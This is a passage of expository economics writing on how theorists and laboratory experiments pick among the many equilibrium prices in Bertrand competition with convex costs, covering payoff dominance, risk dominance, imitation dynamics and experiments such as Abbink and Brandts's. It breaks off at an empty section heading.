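Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook *The Theory of Industrial Organization* also follows the convention of selecting the most profitable price that firms can sustain in repeated competition. The main attraction of this convention is that it turns a range of prices into a prediction that observers can test. In the earlier linear example with differentiated products, firms that punish a price cut by returning to the one-shot equilibrium for ever can sustain any common price from 3.33 up to

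p = (90 + 70δ)/(27 − 3δ),

or up to the joint-profit maximum of 5 if that is lower. The upper limit is 3.63 for a discount factor δ of 0.1, 4.25 for 0.3 and 4.90 for 0.5. If firms always charge the highest sustainable price, then an economist can predict that a market where rivals notice price cuts sooner, which raises δ, will have higher prices. Without the convention, a price of 3.50 is compatible with all three discount factors, and the model says almost nothing about what a change in δ would do.

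This is a good reason for theorists to adopt the convention, but it isn't evidence that firms behave this way. Payoff dominance can also undermine the threats that sustain high prices. In the earlier two-period example, the firms sustain a price of 6 in the first period by threatening to charge 2 instead of 4.29 in the second if either undercuts. If firms always choose the best equilibrium available, they will charge 4.29 in the second period whatever happened in the first. Undercutting then goes unpunished, so the firms can't sustain the price of 6, and payoff dominance applied in every period predicts 4.29 in both. To predict 6 in the first period, a theorist has to assume that firms choose the best plan at the start and would still carry out a punishment that hurts them both.

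### Firms that expect their rivals to predict them

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) drops Nash equilibrium's assumption that rivals' prices stay fixed when a firm changes its own. Each player instead believes that the others correctly predict its choice and would have correctly predicted a different one. Fourny calls the result a perfectly transparent equilibrium.

He finds this equilibrium by elimination. Suppose two firms with a constant unit cost of 2 and the usual demand of 10 − p can charge only 5 or 6. If both charge 6, each earns 8. If both charge 5, each earns 7.50. If their prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 15 and the other earns nothing. A firm that charges 5 is sure of at least 7.50, so no firm would knowingly accept an outcome that leaves it with nothing. This rules out both outcomes in which the prices differ. Among the remaining outcomes, a firm that charges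 6 is sure of 8, which rules out both charging 5 and leaves only the outcome in which both charge 6.

Fourny proved that such an equilibrium, if it exists, is unique and that no other outcome is better for everyone. His proofs assume that players are never indifferent between two outcomes, which he says a small adjustment to the payoffs can ensure. In his application to Bertrand competition, all firms choose the highest price. This prediction goes further than payoff dominance, which selects only among Nash equilibria. Firms don't undercut because each believes that its rivals would have foreseen it. Fourny notes that this belief can deter undercutting even if it is false, and he suggests that it may suit programs that know each other's code. Firms have little reason to hold the belief if they can change a price before anyone notices.

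### Collusion in a game played once

Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin used payoff dominance to argue that firms can collude without repeated play, threats or communication. As far as they knew, nobody had explicitly addressed how firms would arrive at the collusive price in the cases where Dastidar had shown it to be an equilibrium.

Each firm in their model first chooses its capacity, such as the floor area of a shop. The firms then set prices and hire enough staff to serve every buyer who comes. With capacity fixed, costs are convex in this second stage even if doubling both the floor area and the staff would double sales. In the 2014 paper, which covers two firms, they applied payoff dominance to the choice of prices and to the choice of capacities, and concluded that tacit collusion was the only predictable result.

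Producing beyond capacity is expensive. When firms build less capacity, it therefore costs each of them more to undercut the others and serve the whole market, so they can sustain a higher price. But small capacities also expose firms to limit pricing, in which one firm builds a much larger capacity and charges a price so low that its rivals would lose money by matching it. The 2014 paper left out this possibility, and Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin corrected the omission in 2019. A high price is an equilibrium only if no firm would gain from limit pricing.

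The 2019 paper allows any number of firms and applies payoff dominance once, to the game as a whole. Its example has five firms, demand of 10 − p, constant returns to scale and a price of 1 per unit of capacity or staff. The convexity of costs depends on how much production relies on staff rather than capacity.

| Costs, once capacity is fixed, rise with output to the power | Lowest price that covers all costs | Most profitable price if limit pricing were impossible | Predicted price |
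|---|---|---|---|
| 2.22 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1.67 | 1.97 | 5.70 | 5.58 |
| 1.33 | 1.76 | 5.19 | 3.51 |

When costs are most convex, five firms charge the full collusive price of 6 in a game they play only once. The threat of limit pricing makes little difference to the predicted price when convexity is intermediate, but lowers it by about a third when costs are least convex.

More firms can also mean higher prices in this model, because each firm builds less capacity when it expects a smaller share of the market. With constant returns to scale, the price rises with the number of firms until it reaches the fully collusive level, then stays there. Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin (2020) later added free entry and a minimum firm size to the model in *Soft-Capacity constrained price competition with entry and a minimum firm size*. They found that firms earn no profit but still charge a markup.

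Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin argue that the collusive result is more than a restatement of payoff dominance. In any equilibrium they study, each firm must already have chosen the most profitable capacity for the price it expects, as long as that capacity does not make undercutting worthwhile. This explains the capacities but not the price. With the most convex costs, every price from 2 to 6 is an equilibrium, and only payoff dominance excludes those below 6.

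The model also considers only departures by one firm at a time. In the five-firm case with a price of 6, each firm sells 0.8 units and earns about 4.1 before paying for its capacity. A firm that undercut the others alone would lose money. Two firms that undercut together would each sell 2 units and earn about 6.5, and neither would want to undercut the other. The price of 6 therefore satisfies payoff dominance, but two firms that could coordinate would undercut it. The predictions differ most in markets with many firms, where payoff dominance predicts the collusive price and allowing for joint departures predicts a nearly competitive one.

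### When firms rank the equilibria differently

Payoff dominance doesn't select an equilibrium if the firms disagree about which one is best. For example, firms with costs of 3q² and 4q² disagree over prices between 8 and 8.18. The disagreement can be much wider when firms have different roles. In the market that Pabari and colleagues studied, however, the retailer and the independent seller both preferred the highest equilibrium price when the retailer's fee was 20 percent of the seller's revenue.

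With the same costs and demand but a fee of 60 percent, the model has an equilibrium at every shared price from 0.50 to 0.75. The two firms rank these prices in opposite orders, so no equilibrium in the range is better for both than another. The retailer now earns its profit mainly from the seller's revenue, which is highest at 0.50, so its profit falls from 0.15 to about 0.11 as the price rises to 0.75. The seller keeps only 40 percent of the revenue and pays all the production costs, so it breaks even at 0.50 and earns 0.025 at 0.75.

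Pabari and colleagues first discard any price that a firm could replace with another that never earns it less and sometimes earns it more. In this example, that leaves the prices from 0.70 to 0.75. They then discard any equilibrium that another Pareto-dominates, which removes nothing further here. With another set of costs and fees, this second step removes an equilibrium in which the retailer sells at a lower price. They concede a reasonable case for keeping that equilibrium, because buyers would pay less, but add that the choice makes little difference to their results.

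### A claim about what happens in practice

Anshelevich and Sekar (2018) make a stronger claim in *Price Competition in Networked Markets*, writing that research suggests Pareto-optimal equilibria are the ones that arise in practice in Bertrand markets. For this they cite only Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin (2014), a mathematical paper that uses no industry data in its argument for payoff dominance. Its introduction mentions evidence in one sentence, which describes the result as consistent with Abbink and Brandts's laboratory finding that two firms coordinated remarkably well around a collusive price. The claim about practice therefore rests indirectly on one experiment's results for pairs of firms.

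The citation also fits Anshelevich and Sekar's own use of the idea poorly. They study networks in which each seller owns one link and buyers need a complete path from one point to another. They show that if no single link is indispensable, there is an equilibrium in which each seller charges the cost of its last unit, and that it gives buyers and sellers together the largest possible gain. They want to defend this efficient equilibrium.

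They contrast it with an equilibrium in which 100 sellers each charge 98 and sell only 0.02 units. No seller can gain by cutting its price, because it would then have to supply all 2 units at a prohibitive cost. Every seller would earn more in the efficient equilibrium, and buyers would also be better off because the price is lower.

Despite that comparison, sellers can earn more in another equilibrium than in the efficient one. The simplest network without an indispensable link has two parallel links, and with demand of 10 − p and costs of q²/2 it is the same as the two-firm market. The efficient price is 3.33, but both sellers earn more at 4.29, which is also an equilibrium. The equilibrium at 3.33 is Pareto-optimal only if buyers' interests count too, since buyers would lose from any higher price.

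Anshelevich and Sekar reach the efficient price through a separate condition they call local dominance, which requires that no seller would gain if a few buyers switched sellers at the current prices. The condition fails at 4.29, because a seller's last unit costs it 2.86 and it would gain from each additional buyer. It holds at 3.33, where the last unit costs exactly what it sells for and neither seller wants more or fewer buyers. Local dominance therefore excludes the equilibrium at 4.29, which payoff dominance selects.

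## Why uncertainty about rivals favours a lower price

A firm that charges 4.29, the price that payoff dominance predicts in the two-firm market, sells nothing if its rival charges even slightly less. The price is therefore attractive only to a firm that is fairly sure its rival won't undercut it. A firm may know the demand and its rival's costs exactly and still not know what price the rival will choose, which economists call strategic uncertainty. Theories that account for this uncertainty mostly predict a price below that of the firms' best equilibrium.

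### Risk dominance in the two-firm market

Risk dominance compares two equilibria at a time. Suppose each firm chooses between two equilibrium prices, 4 and 4.29. One firm's profit is then as follows.

| | Rival charges 4.00 | Rival charges 4.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 4.00 | 7.50 | 6.00 |
| Firm charges 4.29 | 0.00 | 8.16 |

Charging 4.29 instead of 4 earns a firm 2.16 more if its rival charges 4.29, but 7.50 less if the rival charges 4. Harsanyi and Selten compared two equilibria by multiplying the amounts that the two players would each lose by departing alone from each equilibrium. The product is 56.25 when both firms charge 4 and 4.68 when both charge 4.29, so 4 risk-dominates 4.29.

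For identical firms, a simpler calculation gives the same answer. If the rival were equally likely to charge 4 or 4.29, the firm would earn 6.75 on average by charging 4 and 4.08 by charging 4.29. It should charge 4.29 only if it thinks the rival is at least 78 percent likely to do the same.

The risk can be greater when products are differentiated. In the earlier example of two towns with one shop each, a shop that charges 10 while the other charges 2 loses all its customers. Charging 10 instead of 2 earns a shop 4 more if the other charges 10 but 76 less if the other charges 2, so it would have to be 95 percent sure that the other will charge 10 before doing so itself.

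In 1995 Harsanyi published a new theory of equilibrium selection that relied on risk dominance and dropped the priority he had earlier given to payoff dominance.

### Comparing near and distant prices

For any two equilibrium prices in the two-firm market, a lower price l risk-dominates a higher price h when

v₁(l) > v₂(h) − v₂(l).

The left side is the profit of a firm that charges l and serves the whole market because its rival charged h. The right side is what each firm gains when they share the market at h instead of l. As the two prices move closer together, the right side shrinks towards zero but the left side does not. A slightly lower price therefore risk-dominates when a firm would make a profit by serving everyone, and a slightly higher price does when it would make a loss. The change occurs at the no-loss price of 10/3, or about 3.33, where v₁ is zero. If firms must set prices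 in steps of 0.01, only 3.34 risk-dominates both of its neighbours.

When two prices are far apart, the higher one can risk-dominate the lower one. If its rival charges 4.29, a firm that charges 3.33 only breaks even and gives up the 8.16 it would earn by matching the rival's price. A firm that charges 4.29 against a rival at 3.33 gives up only 5.56, so 4.29 risk-dominates 3.33.

The comparisons can be circular: 4 risk-dominates 4.29, 3.50 risk-dominates 4, and 4.29 risk-dominates 3.50. The rule then gives no overall winner even among three prices, which is a more serious problem than the infinite number of equilibria that led Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin to set risk dominance aside. The rule leads to 3.33 only if firms compare each price just with neighbouring prices, which makes sense if they already have a good idea of the rival's price and are unsure only about small differences.

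### Adding a little doubt and taking it away

Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010), in *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty*, built a test on this kind of small doubt. Each firm i believes that rival j will charge pⱼ plus a random error. The number t sets the size of the error, and the errors are spread smoothly, so that no single price has a positive probability. The firm therefore sees no chance of an exact tie. Either some rival charges less and the firm earns nothing, or every rival charges more and it serves the whole market. Its expected profit is

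v₁(pᵢ) × ∏ [1 − Φᵢⱼ((pᵢ − pⱼ)/t)],

where Φᵢⱼ is the cumulative distribution of the error and the product runs over all the rivals. The product is the probability that every rival charges more than pᵢ.

The test is to find, for each value of t, prices at which every firm maximises its expected profit given its doubts. An equilibrium is robust to strategic uncertainty if these prices approach it as t falls towards zero and the doubt disappears. Andersson and colleagues proved that the only robust equilibrium is the one in which every firm charges the no-loss price.

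Without ties, a firm's incentive to change its price depends only on whether winning the market is profitable. At a price of 4, a firm that wins earns 6, so it gains by cutting its price slightly to improve its odds of winning. At a price of 3, a firm that wins loses 3.50, so it gains by raising its price to make winning less likely. The only price at which a firm has neither incentive is 3.33.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation t, then n identical firms charge the price at which

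t × v₁′(p) = 0.80 × (n − 1) × v₁(p),

where v₁′(p) is the rate at which a lone seller's profit rises with its price. In the example with demand of 10 − p and costs of q²/2, this gives the following prices.

| Standard deviation of the error | Two firms | Three firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.36 | 3.90 | 3.47 |
| 0.50 | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 0.10 | 3.46 | 3.40 | 3.35 |
| 0.01 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

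Uncertainty about rivals favours a lower price than payoff dominance does only when the uncertainty is fairly small, which with two firms means a standard deviation below about 0.91. When two firms are very unsure of each other, they charge 4.36, which is more than their best equilibrium price, because a small price cut would hardly change the chance of winning.

The price approaches the no-loss price of 3.33 however many firms there are, but the number of firms affects how quickly. The best equilibrium price falls as firms are added, so the gap between it and 3.33 narrows from 0.95 with two firms to 0.22 with ten. Uncertainty about rivals therefore does little to help buyers in a market with ten firms. The no-loss price is still more than three times the coalition-proof price of 0.95, which allows for firms undercutting as a group.

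### The assumptions behind the no-loss price

The result holds for a wide class of errors, including normal and exponential ones. The errors don't have to average zero, so a firm may expect its rivals to charge too much or too little, and different firms may hold different beliefs. Andersson and colleagues applied the same test to a bargaining game in which two people each demand a share of a pie and get it only if their demands add up to no more than the whole. In that game, the outcome does depend on the errors. The two split the pie equally if they are equally unsure of each other, and otherwise the one who is less unsure gets more.

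The assumption that firms never expect a tie is more questionable, because it leaves out the profit from sharing the market, v₂, which is the only thing payoff dominance compares. The same paper shows how much this matters with another example, in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. Each receives 2 if the numbers match, and otherwise 1 minus their own number. Every match is an equilibrium, and a player who departs from one loses at least 1. Yet only the match at 0 passes the test, because the probability of a match is zero when errors are smooth.

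Real firms often have good reason to expect an exact match, since many prices are round numbers or stay the same for months. Suppose a firm in the two-firm market thinks its rival will charge exactly 4 with a probability of two thirds, and otherwise slightly more or slightly less with equal probability. If the firm charges 4, it earns 7.50 when the prices match, about 6 when its rival charges more and nothing when its rival charges less, which averages about 6. It also earns about 6 if it cuts its price just enough to be sure of undercutting its rival. If it is any more confident of a match, it has no reason to move from 4. At a price of 3.50, a 15 percent chance of a match is enough. Firms can therefore keep prices above 3.33 despite a little doubt, provided that they have a particular price in mind.

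The test also assumes that firms must serve every buyer. A firm that could turn buyers away would never lose money by having the lowest price. At a price of 3.33, it would sell only 3.33 units and earn 5.56 instead of breaking even, so the test could not single out the no-loss price.

When each unit costs the same to produce, the test still gives the standard prediction that price equals cost. Firms that are slightly unsure of their rivals' prices charge slightly more than cost, and the price falls to cost as the uncertainty disappears. Uncertainty about rivals' costs has a similar effect. Andersson and colleagues note that Daniel Spulber studied this kind of uncertainty in 1995 and found a single equilibrium, in which prices approach average cost as the number of firms grows.

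The no-loss price is appealing partly because it matches the price of 24 that laboratory firms often chose in Abbink and Brandts's experiment. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because Andersson and colleagues knew of the result when they developed the test.

### Firms that copy the most successful price

Firms can end up near the no-loss price without calculating anything. In *An evolutionary model of Bertrand oligopoly*, Alós-Ferrer, Ania and Schenk-Hoppé (2000) studied identical firms that have convex costs and see only the prices charged and the profits earned. The firms copy successful prices and occasionally experiment with others. In the long run, only some of the equilibrium prices survive.

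Suppose both firms in the two-firm market charge 4 and earn 7.50 each, and then one cuts its price to 3.90. That firm now serves everyone but earns only 5.19. Its rival earns nothing, so 3.90 looks like the better price and the rival copies it. If one of them then tries 4 again, it earns nothing while the other earns 5.19, so it returns to 3.90.

The direction reverses below 3.33. If both firms charge 2.50 and one raises its price, the other has to serve the whole market and loses 9.38. The firm that raised its price sells nothing but does better than its rival, so the rival copies it. 3.33 is the only price that neither kind of experiment moves the firms away from.

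The experiments succeed when they raise a firm's profit relative to its rivals' profits. An equilibrium price guarantees only that no firm can raise its own profit by experimenting. A firm that copies the leader may therefore follow a move that reduced the leader's profit, as long as it reduced everyone else's by more.

A price is evolutionarily stable if a single firm that departs from it never ends up ahead of the others. Ania (2005), in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, found that with n firms, these prices range from the price at which n − 1 firms would break even to the no-loss price. They are also the long-run prices in the model of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues.

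| Prices | Two firms | Three firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equilibrium prices | 2.00 to 4.29 | 1.43 to 4.00 | 0.48 to 3.55 |
| Prices that survive imitation | 3.33 only | 2.00 to 3.33 | 0.53 to 3.33 |

With three or more firms, imitation rules out the highest equilibrium prices but does little to narrow down the rest. Suppose three firms charge 2.50. If one raises its price, it sells nothing, while the other two share the market and still earn 2.34 each, so they don't copy it. They don't copy a firm that cuts its price either, because that firm has to serve the whole market at a loss. Imitation and small doubts about rivals both rule out the firms' best equilibrium, but with more than two firms, only doubt selects 3.33.

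Ania also showed that a firm in this market never lowers its own profit by copying the most profitable price, if the other firms keep their prices unchanged. Every price that survives imitation is therefore an equilibrium price. The same prices survive if firms care about both their profits and their lead over rivals, because a firm that departs from one of these prices raises neither.

When firms choose quantities, as in Cournot's model, imitation leads to the competitive outcome instead. Suppose two firms have unit costs of 1, and the market price is 10 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each makes 3 units, the price is 4 and each earns 9. If one firm makes 4 units instead, the price falls to 3. That firm's profit drops to 8 and its rival's to 6, so the rival copies the larger output. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved the general result in 1997. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian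 Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended it to a wider class of games, including price competition between firms whose products buyers use together.

Imitation can also push prices below every one-shot equilibrium when products are imperfect substitutes. In the earlier linear example, if one firm cuts its price from the equilibrium of 3.33 to 2.50, its profit falls from 22.22 to 20.83, but its rival's falls further, to 19.44. If both firms charge 2.50, each earns 18.75 and neither can earn more than the other by changing its price, so imitation keeps both prices at 2.50.

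These results depend on firms ignoring their own history. A firm that remembered earning 7.50 at a price of 4 would notice that it earned less at 3.90, and it might return to 4 before its rival also cut its price.

Small differences between firms can also undermine the theory. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior (2008)* shows that Vega-Redondo's prediction fails if fixed costs differ even slightly, because every outcome in which all the firms make the same choice then occurs some of the time in the long run. A similar problem arises in the two-firm price game. At a price of 3.33, a firm left to serve the whole market covers only its production costs. If a rival with slightly lower fixed costs raised its price and sold nothing, it would look more successful, and the other firm would copy the increase. In the same paper's experiments, however, the competitive outcome still predicted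 behaviour well when fixed costs differed, so people may be less sensitive to small differences than the theory implies.

### The minimum-effort experiment

The best-known failure of payoff dominance comes from a laboratory game about effort rather than prices. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students choose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. In each round, a student earned

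$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. The game is a larger version of Mailath's team-of-workers game, with seven equilibria instead of two.

The students started with widely varying efforts, and after each round they learned the lowest effort anyone had chosen. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that 72 percent had fallen to the lowest possible effort within ten rounds. That effort was the most common choice in the tenth round of every session.

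Confusion does not explain the collapse. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could no longer lower a student's payoff, 84 percent chose 7 at once and 96 percent did by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent of the students dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds, although they had just seen that nearly everyone could choose 7.

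Group size mattered a lot. When students played the same game in pairs, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds if they kept the same partner, but their choices showed no clear trend if they changed partners every round.

The payoffs help explain the difference. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, a student should choose 7 only if there is at least an even chance that all of them will choose 7. A student therefore needs to be 50 percent sure of a single partner, but about 95 percent sure of each of 15 others who choose independently. In pairs, risk dominance also favours no effort level over another, because a player loses 10 cents for each step above or below a shared effort. This fits the lack of a trend among students who changed partners.

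Imitation theory explains the collapse in large groups. When a student cuts his effort, his earnings fall, but the earnings of everyone who kept working hard fall by more. Ania shows that the lowest possible effort is the only evolutionarily stable choice in such games, even though every effort level is an equilibrium.

Price competition with convex costs is much like this game. In both, players choose at the same time, the lowest choice determines the outcome, and anyone who chose higher is penalised. The penalty is harsher in the price game, because a firm that charges slightly more than the lowest price sells nothing, whereas one unneeded step of effort costs 10 cents.

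A low choice is safer in the effort game than in the price game. The lowest effort guarantees $0.70 whatever the others do, so effort can keep falling until it reaches the minimum. But a firm that charges less than 3.33 loses money if it has to serve everyone. If prices fell in a similar way in the two-firm price game, they should therefore stop well above 2, the lowest equilibrium price. The experiment is good evidence that large groups can fail to reach an equilibrium they all prefer, but it gives little indication of where prices would settle. Its groups of 14 to 16 are also much larger than most markets in which economists expect firms to coordinate.

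### Whether contact and talk remove the doubt

In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that failures to coordinate are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Other researchers had repeated the collapse in the minimum-effort game with groups of 6 to 14, but many changes to the game prevented it. Groups coordinated better when they were small, when the best equilibrium paid much more than the others, and when they started small and grew slowly. Di Girolamo (2015) confirmed that groups of three coordinate more easily than groups of six.

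Knowing that they will keep the same partner can change how players behave before they have learned anything about each other. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton in which pairs chose between a safe action and a risky one that paid more if both took it. In the first round, 60 percent of those who knew they would keep their partner took the risky action, compared with 30 percent of those who would face a series of strangers. A player with a lasting partner can afford to lose money in the first round to show what he intends to do.

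One experiment in the review also counts directly against risk dominance. Frederick Rankin and colleagues had people in groups of eight play 75 two-person games. Both players earned 1 if they both took the risky action, and a player who took it alone earned nothing. The safe action paid an amount between 0 and 1 that changed from game to game. When it paid more than one half, the safe equilibrium was risk-dominant. Even then, players took the risky action 65 percent of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90 percent of the time in the last ten. Because the payoffs kept changing, players couldn't rely on what had happened in an identical game. They seem to have learned a general rule of aiming for the outcome that was best for both.

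Talk between players can also help. In experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues, coordination failures remained frequent when only one player could send a message but disappeared when both could. Messages appear to help less in games where Aumann's objection to promises applies. That objection does not apply in the two-firm market with convex costs, so talk should be effective there.

Firms in a small, stable industry have several of these advantages, since they face the same few rivals for years and can often see their prices. But they usually can't legally discuss prices, and a new entrant can renew doubt about what rivals will charge. Long contact reduces this doubt, and it also lets firms punish a rival that cuts its price. When two long-standing rivals hold a price of 4.29, they may have learned to trust each other's choices, or each may fear retaliation if it cuts its price.

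## Laboratory markets with many one-shot equilibria

In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets demand and costs and so knows the range of equilibrium prices, whereas economists studying a real industry have to estimate all three. Experiments in which people act as firms and are paid according to their profits are therefore the most direct test of which equilibrium firms select.

### Groups of two, three and four

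In the best-known of these experiments, by Abbink and Brandts, participants played identical firms with convex costs. They set prices repeatedly in fixed groups of two, three or four, and the firms with the lowest price had to serve every buyer, as in Dastidar's model.

A firm in such a market must weigh its profit at each price against what happens if its rivals charge more. With three firms, demand of 10 − p and costs of q²/2, each firm charging the lowest price earns the following.

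| Lowest price | All three charge it | Two charge it | One charges it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 (competitive price) | 3.13 | 2.34 | −9.38 |
| 3.00 | 4.28 | 4.38 | −3.50 |
| 3.33 (no-loss price) | 4.94 | 5.56 | 0.00 |
| 4.00 (best one-shot equilibrium) | 6.00 | 7.50 | 6.00 |
| 5.71 (joint-profit maximum) | 7.14 | 9.95 | 15.31 |

The experiment used different numbers, and the no-loss price was 24. Andersson and colleagues report that pairs often managed to charge the price that maximised their joint profit, although some charged 24. In groups of three and four, 24 was the most common market price. Average prices fell as the number of firms rose, but Abbink and Brandts found that average prices stayed well above the competitive price.

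The results for larger groups count against several theories. Observed prices were above the competitive price and presumably also above the coalition-proof price, which is 2.94 for three firms in the example. Payoff dominance predicts a price above 24, at the top of the equilibrium range.

Even the pairs do not seem to have favoured the best one-shot equilibrium. They were drawn to the joint-profit maximum and to 24, the no-loss price. A payoff table may help explain why. The joint-profit maximum has the highest profit in the column for firms that all charge the same price, and 24 is the first price without a loss in the column for a firm on its own. The best one-shot equilibrium is where the two columns show equal profits, which a participant would notice only by comparing them row by row.

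### Whether the pairs' price was a one-shot equilibrium

Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin cited the pairs' success as support for their theory. That success supports payoff dominance in the one-shot game only if the price the pairs reached was an equilibrium of that game. The size of the gap between that price and 24 suggests it was not.

Suppose that demand is b(A − p), so that buyers stop buying at a price of A, and that q units cost cq². Writing k for b × c, the two prices for a pair of firms are

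no-loss price = Ak/(1 + k)

joint-profit maximum = A(1 + k)/(2 + k).

Dividing the second by the first gives

1 + 1/(k(k + 2)).

The joint-profit maximum is a one-shot equilibrium for two firms only if k is at least 2, which is Dastidar's condition in a more general form. The price that maximizes joint profit can then be at most an eighth above the no-loss price. In the example with costs of 3q², the two prices are 8 and 7.50, which is within this limit. In the market with costs of q²/2, they are 6 and 3.33, which exceeds it.

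With a no-loss price of 24, the limit is 27. Andersson and colleagues describe 24 as much smaller than the collusive price. They would be unlikely to describe it that way if the collusive price were 27 or less, so the pairs were probably charging more than any one-shot equilibrium price. This calculation assumes linear demand and costs that rise with the square of output. If costs jumped at some level of output, a much higher price could be an equilibrium.

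Under the same assumptions, the best one-shot equilibrium for three firms was between 26 and 32, and the competitive price was between 16 and 21. Groups of three that charged 24 priced below their best one-shot equilibrium, but perhaps by only a few points.

### What repetition adds

In fixed groups, the most obvious reason a price above the one-shot range can hold is that firms expect to meet the same rivals again. Applying payoff dominance to the repeated game could explain the pairs' prices as part of the most profitable plan they could sustain, but it would also predict high prices in the larger groups.

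Suppose everyone knows which round is the last, and participants care only about their total earnings. The firms can charge the price that maximizes joint profit until near the end, and their best one-shot equilibrium price in the final rounds. If any firm undercuts, they all charge the lowest equilibrium price from then on and earn nothing. The table shows how many final rounds they need for this threat to deter undercutting in the market with costs of q²/2.

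| Firms | One-time gain from undercutting | Loss in each final round | Final rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6.00 | 8.16 | 1 |
| Three | 8.16 | 6.00 | 2 |
| Four | 9.26 | 4.73 | 2 |

Three or four firms need only one more final round than two firms do, so they could sustain the joint-profit maximum for almost as long. In the experiment, pairs and larger groups differed much more than this calculation suggests. Doubt about rivals is a better explanation, since a firm in a group of four needs three others to have the same plan.

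The calculation also suggests a way to test whether pairs are following the most profitable plan of this kind. If they are, their price should fall in the last round to the best one-shot equilibrium and no further. A fall to the no-loss price would suggest that payoff dominance had little influence on their pricing once no later rounds remained.

Orland (2025) found that even pairs of firms rarely coordinated on high prices when they had increasing returns, meaning that a firm's average cost per unit falls as it makes more. Undercutting is especially tempting in such markets. If each firm pays 4 to open and 2 for each unit, and demand is 10 − p, a firm that undercuts a shared price of 6 raises its profit from 4 to almost 12. Its profit would only double without the opening cost, and would rise by just 60 percent if its costs were instead convex, at q²/2. The pairs in Abbink and Brandts's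 market may have kept prices high partly because of their costs.

### Why larger groups chose 24

Abbink and Brandts gave two explanations for the price of 24. Firms may have copied whichever rival had earned the most, or 24 may have been a focal point, meaning a choice players converge on because it stands out.

The imitation explanation resembles the process Alós-Ferrer and colleagues described, in which firms copy each other's price cuts until they reach the no-loss price. In the market with three firms and costs of q²/2, that price is 3.33. A firm that then cuts its price to 3.20 loses 1.36 while its rivals lose nothing, so they don't copy the cut.

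The price can still fall if two firms happen to cut at the same time. If two of the three charge 3.20, they share the cost of serving the market and earn 5.10 each. The third firm earns nothing, so it has a reason to copy them. Such a coincidence may take a long time, so the price can stay at the no-loss level for many rounds.

This fits the prediction of a simple imitation model in *24*, an early version of Abbink and Brandts's paper (2002). The model predicts that 24 will be the most common price in the medium term, but that prices will eventually converge to the competitive level. If the model is right, a longer experiment would have produced lower prices.

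A focal point doesn't tend to drift in this way. If participants choose 24 because it is the lowest price with no risk of a loss, they have the same reason to choose it in every round. Unlike firms that copy the most profitable rival, they also don't need to know what their rivals earn.

To separate the explanations, Abbink and Brandts added three new versions of the experiment. They found that both mattered, but that imitation mattered more in large markets that lasted a long time. The prediction of a slow decline is therefore most relevant to markets with many firms. The experiment gives less reason to expect prices in small groups to end up at the competitive level.

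The robustness test of Andersson and colleagues also selects the no-loss price, so it offers another explanation. Unlike imitation, it predicts that firms will stay at that price however long they play. Firms arrive at the price by weighing the chances of being undercut or left to serve everyone, so the number doesn't need to stand out, as it does in the focal-point explanation. A finding that 24 was common can't distinguish this explanation from the other two. The pairs are a problem for all three, because a firm that alone undercut their joint-profit-maximizing price would have made a large profit.

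### Firms with unequal costs

Competition authorities often regard similar firms as more likely to collude, because firms with the same costs want the same price and neither has an advantage in a price war. Argenton and Müller (2012), in *Collusion in experimental Bertrand duopolies with convex costs*, tested this belief with pairs of firms that competed repeatedly. In some markets the two firms had the same costs, and in others their costs differed by varying amounts.

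They found no evidence that equal costs led to more collusion. If anything, firms with unequal costs coordinated on higher prices and earned more.

Convex costs make this less surprising. Suppose one firm's costs are q²/2 and the other's are q², and they split the buyers equally. The first firm earns the most at a shared price of 6, and the second at 6.67. But the difference matters little to either firm, since moving from 6 to 6.67 lowers the first firm's profit from 10 to 9.72 and raises the second's from 8 to 8.33.

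The difference in costs also removes the lowest one-shot equilibrium prices, leaving only those from 3.33 to 4.29. Both firms still earn more as the price rises through this range, so the same equilibrium is best for both.

Fear of being left with the whole market may also help to keep the price up. The higher-cost firm's no-loss price is 5, above the entire equilibrium range. At 4.29, it would lose 8.16 if its rival charged slightly more. It therefore has a reason to charge more when it is unsure what its rival will charge, and a rival that understands this has less to fear from charging a high price itself. This is only a possible explanation for Argenton and Müller's result, but it shows that strategic uncertainty doesn't always lower prices when costs differ.

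An earlier version of their study, *Collusion in Experimental Bertrand Duopolies with Convex Costs* (2009), also varied what the firms knew about profits. When costs were equal, full information about profits affected neither the market price nor how long prices took to settle. When costs differed, full information led to higher average prices and faster agreement. A firm can't use its own profits to work out which prices a rival with different costs would accept, so information about the rival's profits is more useful in that case.

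The result for equal costs also bears on the dispute about imitation. If pairs had been copying whichever firm earned more, information about profits should have made a difference. It did not, which fits Abbink and Brandts's conclusion that imitation matters most in large markets. Andersson and colleagues report that firms again gravitated to the no-loss price when costs were equal and information was full.

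The finding about unequal costs may not carry over to firms whose unit costs are constant. Of two such firms, the one with the lower cost can charge just under its rival's cost and take the whole market without its unit cost rising. Dugar and Mitra (2009), in *The Size of the Cost Asymmetry and Bertrand Competition*, studied pairs of this kind and found higher prices when the gap between their costs was smaller. To judge whether unequal costs will prevent collusion, a competition authority would first need to know how each firm's costs change with output.

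### When the best price is obvious

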